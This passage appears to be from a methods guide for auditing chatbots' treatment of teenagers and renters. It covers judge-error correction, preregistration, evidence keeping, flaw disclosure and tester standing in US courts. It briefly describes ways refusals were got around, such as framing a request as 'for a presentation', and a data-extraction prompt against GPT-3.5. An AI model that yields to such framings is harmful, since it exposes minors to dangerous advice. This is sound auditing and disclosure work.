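The numerator subtracts the 6% of replies that the judge would flag even if none were harmful. The denominator corrects for the harmful replies the judge misses and for the slightly too many false alarms subtracted in the numerator. In round numbers, about 45 of the 1,000 replies are harmful. The judge catches 43 of them and wrongly flags 57 of the 955 harmless ones, so most of its flags are mistakes even though it classifies 94% of replies correctly.

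The auditor needs both error rates for this correction, so a single accuracy figure, like the 94% reported for the age-gating study's judge, is not enough. If 6% of replies were harmful, a judge that never flagged anything would also be 94% accurate.

To estimate the two rates, people have to label a sample of replies, and this adds uncertainty. If the auditor's estimates come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval from zero to about 9%. They suggest labeling more of whichever kind of reply reduces the uncertainty most. In this example, that means labeling about nine harmless replies for every harmful one, because false alarms matter most when harm is rare.

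It might be better to estimate the rate without the judge. If people coded 200 randomly chosen replies and found nine harmful ones, the interval would be about 2% to 8%, which is narrower. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with 94% sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels only if the true rate is between about 8% and 92%. For rare harms, an auditor can still use the judge to find examples, then have people estimate the rate from a random sample.

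### How good current judges are

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Newer models may do better, but an auditor still has to check the judge on replies from the audit itself, because neither benchmark concerned harm to teenagers.

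The choice of judge can affect scores more than the choice of prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge 141 replies to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular replies added another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by about half but cost nine times as much.

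Kaplan found that most of the noise in his tests came from the models under study, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge. His result probably differs from Messing's because Messing counted disagreement between judges, which an auditor who uses only one judge never sees. Averaging several judges does not fix a mistake that they all make. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected rates can become unstable when the human-labeled sample is small, and that statistical checks can reveal a poor judge but can't make the comparison reliable.

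A judge's errors do less damage in a comparison if its error rates are the same for both groups. With the judge in the invented example, the gap between the two flagged rates would be 88% of the true gap, which is too small but in the right direction. The comparison is less reliable if the error rates differ between groups. For example, a judge that sees "I'm 14" in the transcript may apply a stricter standard to the reply, and the auditor would then mistake the judge's strictness for a difference in the chatbot's behavior. The auditor can check for this by estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each group, or try to prevent it by hiding the age from the judge.

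### Multiple comparisons and preregistration

An auditor who tests 18 independent differences at the usual 5% level has a 60% chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if none of the differences is real. Morosini and colleagues faced this problem on X when they tested the average effects of three traits on six kinds of content. Two of their 18 p-values were below 0.05 (0.024 and 0.031).

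They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results an auditor reports as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank / number of tests. With 18 tests, the smallest has to be below 0.0028 and the second smallest below 0.0056, unless a larger p-value further down the list meets its own limit. Neither of the two results remained significant. Even the p-value of 0.004 from the matched accounts would miss the 0.0028 limit if it were the only small one among 18.

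The researchers presented the effects on individual personas as exploratory and relied on six joint tests of whether those effects varied at all. All six results remained statistically significant after the correction. The audit is therefore better evidence that X responds to some personas' traits than that it responds to any particular one.

Choosing one main outcome before the audit avoids much of this problem. In a preregistration, the auditor writes down that outcome, the number of accounts, the rubric, the rules for excluding data and the planned analysis, then files this plan with a registry that records the date. Some registries can keep a plan private for a time, so a covert auditor can preregister without warning the company.

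The plan should also name the judge's exact version and instructions. Messing cites a study in which 31% of hypotheses tested with labels from leading language models led to wrong conclusions under some choices of model and prompt. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing among such settings.

An auditor who preregisters a study can still learn from a pilot. Kaplan first tried questions on seven traits and chose the two that had shifted most clearly. Reporting the pilot results for those two would have exaggerated the shifts, because he had picked the traits for their large shifts. He therefore wrote new questions for both traits and reported only the answers to those.

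### Product changes and before-and-after comparisons

A company can update its chatbot in the middle of an audit without telling anyone. If the auditor tests teenagers' accounts in the first week and adults' accounts in the second, an update between them could look like a difference in how the chatbot treats the two groups. Testing both groups over the same period, in random order, largely prevents this.

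The auditor also needs a way to notice updates. Stanusch and colleagues discovered only by chance that Copilot had begun to block far fewer election questions. Sending a small fixed set of prompts every few days would have revealed roughly when this happened. An auditor who finds such a change should analyze the results from before and after it separately, since an average of the two may not match how the system behaved in either period.

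Ordinary variation can look like an update. Kaplan therefore recommends a "null test", which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If their scores differ by three points, a later change of three points means little. He also shows why the auditor should keep the product's mode constant. He retrained a small model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior was indistinguishable from that of a model retrained only on correct advice, but the harm appeared when reasoning was turned off. If an app switches between quick and slower modes, an auditor could mistake the switch for a change in the model.

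The problem is hardest to avoid when the audit is about a change, such as the launch of a teen version. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes everything that happened in the meantime to the launch. An unchanged comparison group, made up of accounts that the launch does not affect, shows what else was happening. In this invented example, the auditor measures how often a chatbot refers users to help:

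| | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' accounts | 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| Adults' accounts | 60% | 70% | +10 points |

The adults did not get the teen version, so their increase probably came from a general update. The estimated effect of the launch is the difference between the two changes:

(74 − 60) − (70 − 60) = 4 points

Without the adults' accounts, the auditor would have attributed a 14-point change to the launch. Comparing two changes also requires a lot of data, because the result combines the uncertainty of four rates. With 200 independent conversations behind each rate, the 95% interval around the 4-point estimate would extend about 13 points in each direction, so the launch might have had no effect.

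This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the launch. That is more believable if several measurements before the launch show the two groups' results rising and falling together, for instance over a month. Adults are a poor comparison if the general update itself treats teenagers differently. If the company releases the feature in one country first, teenagers' accounts in another country may be a better choice. Accounts like these could have helped Common Sense Media tell whether ChatGPT named hotlines less often because of the teen version or because of a model update.

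A comparison can also show that the test itself has not changed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the API version of ChatGPT-5 reversed its behavior within two months, while ChatGPT-4o, tested on the same 14 opening prompts, stayed about the same. A change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected both models, so it is more likely that OpenAI changed ChatGPT-5.

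## Keeping evidence, reporting and answering the company

CCDH recorded its *Fake Friend* conversations with ChatGPT in July 2025. In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI, and CCDH said its research was helping the state's case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Auditors may therefore have to defend a conversation against people who want to discredit it more than a year after recording it. If the company has changed the product by then, nobody can check the result by repeating the test.

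### What to save

The United Nations human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* is a guide to collecting online evidence of human rights abuses and international crimes, and much of it suits a chatbot audit. For evidence to be used in court, it sets a minimum record of the page's web address, its source code and an image of the full page. Investigators should also note who captured the page, from which network address, at what time and under what invented identity. An auditor usually can't save the source code of a phone app's screen, so a screen recording matters more for apps.

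Each record answers a different objection:

| Record | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, including the harmless parts | "You quoted the reply out of context." |
| Screen recording, starting at registration | "You edited the text" or "You left out the warning we showed." |
| Timestamps from a synchronized clock, with the time zone | "That feature was not active yet." |
| App version, device and any model name on the screen | "You tested an old version." |
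| Account settings before and after each session | "You set up the account wrongly." |
| List of all runs, including failed and discarded ones | "You picked the worst results." |
| File hashes made on the day of the test | "You changed the files afterward." |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in a transcript changes the code, so a matching hash shows that the file is the same as when the auditor hashed it. An auditor could still edit a file before hashing it, but emailing each day's hashes to a lawyer or another outsider limits the time for doing so.

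A hash also can't prove that the conversation was real, because anyone can alter a web page in their own browser before recording it. The company's logs are better evidence. Auditors should save any identifier the product gives a conversation, so that the company can find the conversation in its logs.

The charge that an auditor reported only selected runs is harder to answer. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking, as Stanford HAI notes. OpenAI also said that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples. An auditor can prepare for this charge by numbering the runs in advance and recording what happened to each, so that readers can notice a missing run and ask why. The tester should write down the reason for discarding a run before anyone has scored it. If the auditor gives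 the company a list of the test accounts, the company can count the conversations on them, but it can't rule out runs on unlisted accounts.

A missing parental alert leaves nothing to photograph, so it needs different records. For its late-2026 test, CCDH left the linked accounts alone for at least a day before testing. Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that alerts reached the British and Irish parent accounts within 15 minutes of the testers first raising suicide and self-harm. The researchers checked the American and Canadian parents' inboxes and in-app notifications for at least five days after the tests and found none. The wait and the later checks make it unlikely that the accounts were still linking or that the alerts were merely late.

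The exception to saving everything is sexual material involving a child, which may be a crime even to possess. If a chatbot produces any, the tester should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and call a lawyer about reporting it to the authorities.

### Reporting a flaw before publication

In March 2025 more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre, proposed a standard way for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. People who found a flaw tended to email the developer and hear nothing more, or to post it on social media. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the three parts of the proposal: a standard report form with rules of good conduct, legal and account protection for testers, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass reports to every company affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how companies might subscribe to labels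 at such a center, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

A working version of the form followed in 2026. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Most asked only for the model's name or left further details about the faulty system to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers they also need the version, the location and the means of access, such as the website or the API. The new form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The optional ones include conversation identifiers, steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and the reporter's plans for publication. Reporters can download the finished report without sending it to anyone, or send it to several developers and incident databases at once.

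A covert auditor can use this form even if the company has its own. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that most channels for reporting jailbreaks require overly broad nondisclosure agreements, and an auditor who signs one could lose the right to publish. A dated letter to the company's safety and legal teams avoids this, though a safe harbor like HackerOne's may cover only research reported under the company's program.

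### Advance notice and narrow repairs

Telling the company first can protect people. In late 2023 researchers found that GPT-3.5, when asked to repeat certain words a thousand times, eventually produced scraps of real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. They worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before publishing it, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025). Publishing before the fix would have shown others how to extract the data.

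But a company that knows the test prompts can fix the answers to those prompts and leave the cause in place. In January 2026 The Guardian alerted Google to misleading health information in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that Google removed the summaries for specific questions about liver tests, but slightly reworded questions still produced them. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that the reworded questions also stopped producing summaries hours after The Guardian published that finding. Outsiders can't tell whether Google had fixed the cause or blocked a few more phrases.

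An auditor can hold back some prompts to measure whether a company's repair works beyond the prompts it was shown. Suppose 200 prompts draw harmful replies 40% of the time. The auditor divides them at random, shows the company 100 and repeats all 200 a month later. If the rate falls to 5% for the prompts the company saw and 38% for the others, the company has mostly blocked the wording of the test. If the rates fall to 5% and 7%, the repair works more generally. The two halves need separate accounts, because a company that knows an account can read every prompt sent from it. The auditor should reveal the accounts used for the held-back prompts after the retest.

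How long to wait before publishing depends on whether secrecy protects anyone. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw, because attackers can't exploit a flaw they don't know about. A teenager who asks for a diet plan can get a dangerous one without knowing about the flaw, so waiting 90 days would mainly keep parents uninformed. A new method of defeating safeguards is more like a software flaw, and the auditor can publish the failure rate while withholding the method. The sample report in *FLARE-AI* gives a planned disclosure time of 1 to 30 days, which seems sensible for most chatbot audits.

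Telling the company early also reveals the audit, so auditors should specify in the audit plan which findings are dangerous enough to report at once, even if that spoils the remaining tests.

### The right of reply

Besides requesting any repair, the auditor should ask the company to respond to the report's factual claims before publication. The letter should state each claim in a form the company can confirm or deny. For example, the company can check its records against "We linked these accounts at 2 p.m. on September 3, sent these messages at 4 p.m. on September 5 and received no alert by September 10", whereas "Your alerts are unreliable" invites a general defense. The letter should also give the number of runs, the failure rates, the scoring rules and any quotation the auditor plans to use. It need not include the draft's conclusions, the testers' names or the prompts held back for a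 retest.

In the letter, the auditor should ask about what they can't see: whether the feature was active, whether a filter or a person flagged the conversation, and whether the company changed the product during the test. When OpenAI reviewed Common Sense Media's draft, for instance, the testers learned of a delay in linking accounts.

Two weeks is usually a fair deadline for the company's reply, because the company has to find the accounts and consult several teams. A day may be enough to write a press statement but not to check logs. The auditor can grant more time if the company asks a specific question, but shouldn't let an open-ended investigation delay publication indefinitely. Asking for a reply also makes it harder to accuse the auditor of not caring whether the report was true.

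If the company shows that a fact is wrong, the auditor should correct it and recalculate the results. If the company disputes the interpretation, the auditor should put its answer beside the finding and its full statement in an appendix. Google told The Guardian that its clinicians had found much of the information "not inaccurate", according to iAfrica. The Guardian objected partly because the summaries ignored differences such as age and sex. A range of normal test results can be accurate and still mislead a patient to whom it doesn't apply, so readers need to see both the criticism and Google's answer.

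A company may also reply that the results are out of date. CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and found that eight would help plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Some of the companies pointed to a fix or newer models. An auditor who gets this answer can repeat the test to see whether the product has improved, and publish both results with their dates, since an improvement doesn't make the earlier result wrong.

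### Releasing the prompts

Other people can repeat an audit only if they have the prompts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) printed all 60 prompts from *Fake Friend*, including questions about hiding food and buying alcohol underage. Most of these give a reader no new ability to do harm. The answers are more dangerous, and CCDH blanked out drug doses in those it reproduced. It did publish the trick of saying that a request was "for a presentation". That seems defensible, because many teenagers would think of it themselves and parents benefit from knowing how easy it is to get around a refusal. But a long prompt that the auditor refined over many attempts to defeat a filter should go only to the company and to researchers who agree to protect it.

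Withholding prompts makes it easier to hide a biased test. The auditor can reduce this problem by describing each withheld prompt, letting an independent researcher inspect the full set, and publishing a hash of the file that contains the prompts. If the auditor releases the file later, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed.

Results for each prompt are also worth publishing. The appendix to *Fake Friend* shows that 36 of the 60 prompts drew at least one harmful response through the API, compared with 45 in the app, which readers couldn't learn from the headline figure of 53%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers sent each prompt to the API 20 times and tried to get around refusals in the app, but it is some evidence that the API figure did not exaggerate the app's failures.

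### Privacy and closing the accounts

Although the persona is invented, the records may contain real information, such as a tester's voice, home network address or private notifications. Recording on a separate device keeps most of this out. The auditor should remove the rest from the published copies and keep the originals under restricted access.

The company keeps its own copy of the conversations. CCDH switched off the setting that lets OpenAI use chats to improve its models, so that harmful answers from the test would not become training material. Such settings don't control everything that may happen to the data. Brinsa describes a $10 million bid in Character.AI's bankruptcy for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring those records without asking users again. The possibility of such a transfer is another reason to keep real people's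 details out of a persona's messages.

After the tests end, auditors should download the data and leave the accounts idle until the company has replied and any retest is over, because deleting the accounts sooner could destroy the logs that would settle a dispute. Auditors can then give the company the full list of accounts, ask it to exclude them from its statistics, and close them, unless a lawyer advises keeping them for a likely lawsuit.

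### Funding and other interests

Audits cost money, and some of it may come from the AI companies being audited. The Youth AI Safety Institute started with an annual budget of $20 million, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders. The institute says that it alone controls its research and published results. In its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, it discloses that its funders include makers of products it evaluates, and it names them on another page of its website.

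Common Sense Media has other ties to OpenAI. The two announced a partnership on AI guidelines and education in 2024 (THE Journal, *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*, 2024). In January 2026 they jointly backed a California ballot measure that Common Sense Media (2026) had written on children's use of AI.

The institute still rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", which is good evidence that OpenAI's support did not buy a favorable rating. But a funder can also gain from a harsh rating of a competitor. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* notes that Common Sense Media had earlier called ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". Nothing suggests that Anthropic influenced either rating, and the products may differ. Readers can better judge whether the products explain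 the difference in ratings if the auditor tests competing products in the same way and uses scorers who don't know which product wrote each reply.

Auditors should name in the report any funder that makes or competes with the tested product, state how much it gave, and say whether it chose the topic or saw the results early. A statement that "some funders make AI products" is too vague. Auditors should also disclose consulting work, shareholdings, joint campaigns and plans to sue.

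### A reporting checklist

During the tests:

- Number every run in advance, and record why any run failed or was discarded.
- Save the full transcript, screen recording, time, app version and account settings.
- Hash the files the same day and send the hashes to an outsider.

Before publication:

- Report urgent dangers at once, and read the terms of any reporting form before accepting them.
- Hold back a random set of prompts, on separate accounts, for a retest.
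- Send the company every factual claim, with enough detail to check it, and a deadline.
- Correct errors, and repeat any test that the reply puts in serious doubt.

In the report:

- Name the product, plan, country, language and dates beside the main result.
- Give the number of accounts, runs and failures, with the margin of error.
- Explain how people or software scored the replies, and any change from the registered plan.
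- Print the company's objections beside the findings they concern, and date any retest.
- Release the prompts and the results for each one, or explain what is missing and who has checked it.
- Name the funders and any other interest in the outcome.

After publication:

- Give the company the full list of test accounts once any retest is over.
- Keep the original files, and ask a lawyer before deleting anything.
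- Publish corrections where readers of the original will see them.

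## Using test results in court and before regulators

If a company ignores an audit report, the auditor may want a court to order changes. US federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Injury can be hard to show for a tester who posed as a renter, because she never wanted the apartment and may have expected the chatbot to fail. The Supreme Court has let some testers sue since 1982. A separate rule applies to the organizations that send them, and courts have made it much stricter in recent years.

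### A right to a truthful answer

The defendant in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) owned apartments near Richmond, Virginia. A nonprofit called Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME) suspected the company of steering renters by race and sent two employees to ask what was available. According to their complaint, the company told Coleman, the Black tester, that it had no vacancies and told Willis, the white tester, that it did. Both sued, together with HOME and a Black man who had really wanted to rent.

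The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Supreme Court held that this gives everyone an enforceable right to truthful information about housing. Coleman was told such a lie, so she could sue even though she expected it and had no intention of renting. Willis was told the truth, so he had no claim as a tester. HOME could sue for its own damages if, as it alleged, the steering had impaired its counseling and referral services.

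Coleman established the right but could not use it because she had missed the 180-day deadline for suing. Congress has since extended the deadline for private suits to two years, but an auditor who spends a long time on analysis and negotiation could still miss it.

In a matched comparison of sock puppets, then, only the person behind the worse-treated account could have a claim like Coleman's. If a white auditor poses online as a Black renter and a leasing bot gives her false information, the words "any person" may well protect her, but the Court in *Havens* did not have to decide that because Coleman was Black. A housing group that expects to sue can avoid the question by using testers who have the trait under study.

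### TransUnion and Acheson Hotels

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete harm from the violation of a legal right, even a right Congress created. This ruled out a natural reading of *Havens*, that the violation alone was enough of an injury. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. Only those 1,853 could sue over the false label, because it had not harmed the people whose reports nobody else had read.

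A landlord could now argue that a false answer did not harm a tester who was not looking for a home. The tester could reply that being treated worse because of race is a concrete harm in itself, which courts have long accepted. That reply should still succeed in a case like Coleman's because *TransUnion* did not overrule *Havens*, but it is weaker when the tester complains only of missing information.

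In *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023), the Supreme Court left open whether people can sue hotels for omitting accessibility information if they don't plan to stay there. Deborah Laufer, who has a disability, had brought such suits against hotels whose websites did not say whether they had accessible rooms. After a lower court disciplined her lawyer, she dropped her pending suits. The Court dismissed the case as moot, but noted that lower courts still disagreed about whether people like her could sue.

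Justice Clarence Thomas would have ruled against Laufer. As *Informational Injury, Standing, and the Missed Opportunity in Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* explains, he thought Coleman had her own right to the information and Laufer did not. His opinion is not binding, but the distinction is useful for auditing AI systems. A chatbot that gives one user false information about a vacancy resembles the agent who lied to Coleman, while a help page that fails to mention a delay in parental alerts is closer to Laufer's hotel websites, because it omits the same information for every reader.

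### When an organization can sue

For decades, many courts let a nonprofit sue if the defendant's conduct frustrated its mission and it spent money in response. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reading of *Havens* in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone, citing their spending on studies, petitions and public education. The Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's action.

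The Court explained that HOME's case was different because HOME also ran a counseling service. False information about vacancies interfered with that service directly, much as a manufacturer harms a retailer by selling it defective goods. The Court also rejected the argument that it should grant standing because otherwise nobody might be able to sue. That makes it harder for covert auditors to sue, who often investigate harms that the people affected cannot see.

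The Fifth Circuit had already taken a strict view of testing costs in *Louisiana Fair Housing Action Center v. Azalea Garden Properties* (2023). Over several years, five testers asked an apartment complex whether a criminal record would count against them. Staff said the computer system would automatically reject applicants with a record, although the written policy disregarded misdemeanors more than five years old. The center argued that a blanket ban would exclude Black renters more often than white renters.

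The judges never reached that argument. The center said it had spent money on the tests, but testing was its routine work. It had also paid for local outreach, which it did whenever it found discrimination. Its best argument was that the case had taken staff away from other projects, including an annual conference, but it did not say that it had canceled or postponed any of them. The judges added that fighting discrimination at the complex seemed to advance the center's mission rather than impair it. By this reasoning, an organization that specializes in audits will find it harder to claim the cost of an audit as an injury.

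Three appeals courts have since applied the 2024 decision to nonprofits:

- In *Fair Housing Center of Metropolitan Detroit v. Singh Senior Living* (2025), the Sixth Circuit considered claims that a company running homes for older people had given false information about sign-language services. The lower court had accepted the center's spending on tests as an injury. The Sixth Circuit held that spending alone was not enough, but it did not decide that the center lacked standing. It sent the case back so that the center could gather evidence of harm to its core work, including harm from the false information itself.
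- The Second Circuit went further in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), a case about software that checks renters' criminal records. The center had investigated the software, helped people it suspected of having lost housing because of it, and changed its training courses. The judges called this advocacy and informational work and ruled that the center had no standing. It had tried to withdraw its claim five months after the hearing, but they refused and decided the issue anyway.
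- On August 7, 2026, eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit ruled on the issue in *Arizona Alliance for Retired Americans v. Mayes*, a dispute over voter registration. They held that diverting resources may be evidence of an injury but is not an injury itself. They also overruled the standing analysis in several earlier cases. One was a 2012 decision that had let fair-housing groups sue Roommate.com, a website that matched people looking for shared homes.

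The Ninth Circuit's ruling matters most for AI audits, because several of the largest AI companies are based in California. A nonprofit that only tests their products and publishes the results would find it hard to sue them in federal court there.

Organizations that also serve clients directly have a better chance of establishing standing. In *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Deutsche Bank National Trust* (2025), twenty housing groups, including HOME from the 1982 case, accused a bank and its contractors of neglecting foreclosed houses in nonwhite neighborhoods. They had inspected houses in 30 metropolitan areas against a checklist of 35 faults. Judge Manish Shah, of the federal district court in Chicago, held that the groups had standing to seek damages because they all offered housing counseling and referrals. Neglected houses left their counselors with fewer homes to offer clients, and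 he compared such houses to the defective goods in the Supreme Court's example.

The Connecticut Fair Housing Center was a similar organization, but the Second Circuit turned it away eleven months after the Chicago ruling. The two rulings do not strictly conflict, because they involved different defendants and different harms. But nobody in the Chicago case disputed that the center offered counseling and referrals, while the Connecticut center, in its case against CoreLogic, relied on the claim that it had been forced to divert resources and that its mission had been frustrated. An organization's proof of its work may therefore matter as much as the work itself.

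Although Shah found that the groups had standing, he dismissed their request for an injunction because they had no evidence that the conduct was continuing. He also excluded parts of the testimony of six of their seven experts, left them with only one claim, and saw legitimate concerns about overbilling and sloppy accounting in their cost records. An auditor who wants a court to order changes should repeat the key tests shortly before suing. A counseling group should record harm to its services as it happens, separately from the cost of the audit. For example, if a leasing bot falsely reports a vacancy and a counselor spends an afternoon preparing a client's application for it, the group should note the client, the date and the hours lost.

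### Open Communities v. Harbor Group

The closest precedent for an audit of a leasing chatbot began with a real renter. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher, wanted an apartment in the Chicago suburb of Wheeling. The AI leasing agent on the website of the property manager, Harbor Group, told her it would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a nonprofit in nearby Evanston.

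Open Communities investigated for more than six months and found that the AI agent also rejected vouchers at other Harbor properties. In its 2024 announcement of the settlement, the group said it had investigated more than 100 of these properties but did not explain how its investigators questioned the agent or whether they used invented renters. On September 25, 2023, the group and Richardson sued Harbor and PERQ, which supplied the software, in federal court in Chicago.

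The Fair Housing Act does not mention vouchers, so the plaintiffs needed a link to race. They relied on disparate impact, the theory that a rule can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough reason, even unintentionally. *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), the group's announcement of the suit, reports that Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area. A bot that rejects every voucher holder would therefore reject Black renters far out of proportion to their share of the population.

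The parties settled in January 2024 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* describes its main terms:

- Harbor would not deny housing to voucher holders solely because of their source of income.
- For two years, it would report voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities.
- PERQ would not supply any client with a bot that broke the Fair Housing Act by automatically rejecting voucher holders.
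- Open Communities would help both companies write the bot's answers about vouchers, and would provide fair-housing training.

The companies admitted no wrongdoing and said they had settled only to avoid the cost of litigation. The financial terms are confidential.

This was a good result for a nonprofit with one complainant, because PERQ's promise covered all its clients and so could protect renters who had never heard of Harbor. But the court did not decide whether the bot had broken the law, and the settlement leaves open whether a tester could have brought the case alone.

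Richardson's role was probably very important, because Richardson had lost a chance at a home. A tester who asks about vouchers and hears "we don't accept them" has received a truthful answer about an arguably illegal policy, so *Havens* does not clearly help her. Open Communities also had a stronger claim than a group that only runs tests, because it provides housing counseling. It was another of the twenty groups in the Deutsche Bank case.

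The CoreLogic decision has since given software suppliers a new defense. A landlord had refused to let a disabled man move in with his mother after CoreLogic's software reported a shoplifting charge. The Second Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act excludes no type of defendant, which helps people suing AI companies. But it also held that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, because the landlord chose which records mattered and made the final decision. PERQ could have made a similar argument if Harbor had set the voucher policy. The argument seems weaker when a bot turns renters away itself, before any employee sees their names. An auditor can gather evidence on this by recording whether the bot ends the inquiry or passes it to a person.

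### Suing over a fake teenager

A teen-safety audit fits these rules badly. Suppose an adult opens an account as a 13-year-old, links it to a colleague's parent account and writes about suicide, and no alert arrives. The invented child can't sue, and the adult was never in danger and knew the alert might not come. Coleman didn't need an apartment either, but a statute entitled her to a truthful answer about whether one was available. No federal statute gives "any person" a similar right to a working parental alert or a safe reply.

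Paying for the account might not help much. The auditor could say that she lost money on a subscription whose safety feature did not work. The company would answer that she bought it to see whether the feature worked, so its advertising had not misled her.

The nonprofit that employs her would also have trouble, because the failed alert gave it a finding to publish and did not disrupt its work. A group that counsels families in crisis would have a better argument if its counselors had relied on the alerts and missed an emergency.

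State legislatures have begun to regulate chatbots. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if they have suffered "an injury in fact", a requirement that a tester may not meet.

Auditors are in a better position when the audit concerns discrimination that an existing law forbids. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighboring states, ruled that testers who had applied for jobs they did not want could sue under the federal law against employment discrimination. Someone who tests a hiring chatbot could rely on that decision, though it predates *TransUnion*.

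In most teen-safety cases, the likely plaintiff is a family whose child was harmed. An audit can support the family's case by showing that the failure was not isolated and by showing what the company knew. If an auditor wrote to the company in September about missing alerts and a child was harmed in November, the dated letter would make it hard for the company to say that it had no warning.

The company's terms may keep either kind of plaintiff out of court. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 send most disputes with US users to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of accepting them. An auditor who might sue would need to opt out for each account within that period. A lawsuit may also prompt the company to countersue over the false account details.

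### State courts

The federal rules on standing come from the US Constitution's limits on federal courts, and state courts can set their own rules. A company from another state can often move a case to federal court, but if the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the judge has to send it back to state court.

State law can also make a case simpler. In 2024, the nonprofit Housing Rights Initiative sued landlords and brokers in the Boston area in Massachusetts state court, accusing them of rejecting testers who posed as voucher holders. Massachusetts directly bans discrimination against voucher holders, so the group did not need to prove a disproportionate effect on Black renters.

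California law makes it easier for organizations to sue than for testers. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let an association of doctors sue under the unfair competition law because it had diverted staff time to respond to an insurer's policy. The time must serve the organization's existing mission, and time spent preparing a lawsuit does not count. A children's safety group that warned parents about a chatbot's false promises could argue that it meets this test, although the same work would probably not be enough to let it sue in federal court.

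For individual testers, however, California law can be stricter than *Havens*. In *Thurston v. Omni Hotels* (2021), a blind woman sued over a hotel website that her screen-reading software could not use. She lost because the jury found that she never intended to book a room, and a state appeals court agreed that the state's civil rights law required a genuine intention to use the service.

The District of Columbia has the most useful law for auditors. Its consumer protection statute lets individuals and nonprofits sue over goods or services that they "purchased or received in order to test or evaluate". A sock-puppet auditor could plausibly use it to sue a company that advertises a safety feature to Washington families and does not deliver it. The word "received" might cover a free account. The auditor would still have to prove that the company broke the law, for example by misleading consumers.

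### Suits by governments

A state attorney general can avoid most of these problems. State consumer laws generally let the attorney general seek penalties and court orders without showing that the state or the investigator who ran the test was injured. The company's arbitration clause does not bind the state. The state can also demand internal records to check whether a failure on a few test accounts affected real users.

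New Mexico has relied heavily on test accounts. Its investigators posed as children on Facebook and Instagram, and the state sued Meta in December 2023. It alleged that the platforms had shown the accounts sexual material and exposed them to adults seeking sex with children. In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The jury also heard from former employees and saw internal documents, so the verdict does not show that test accounts alone would have been enough. New Mexico used a similar decoy account in a 2024 suit against Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

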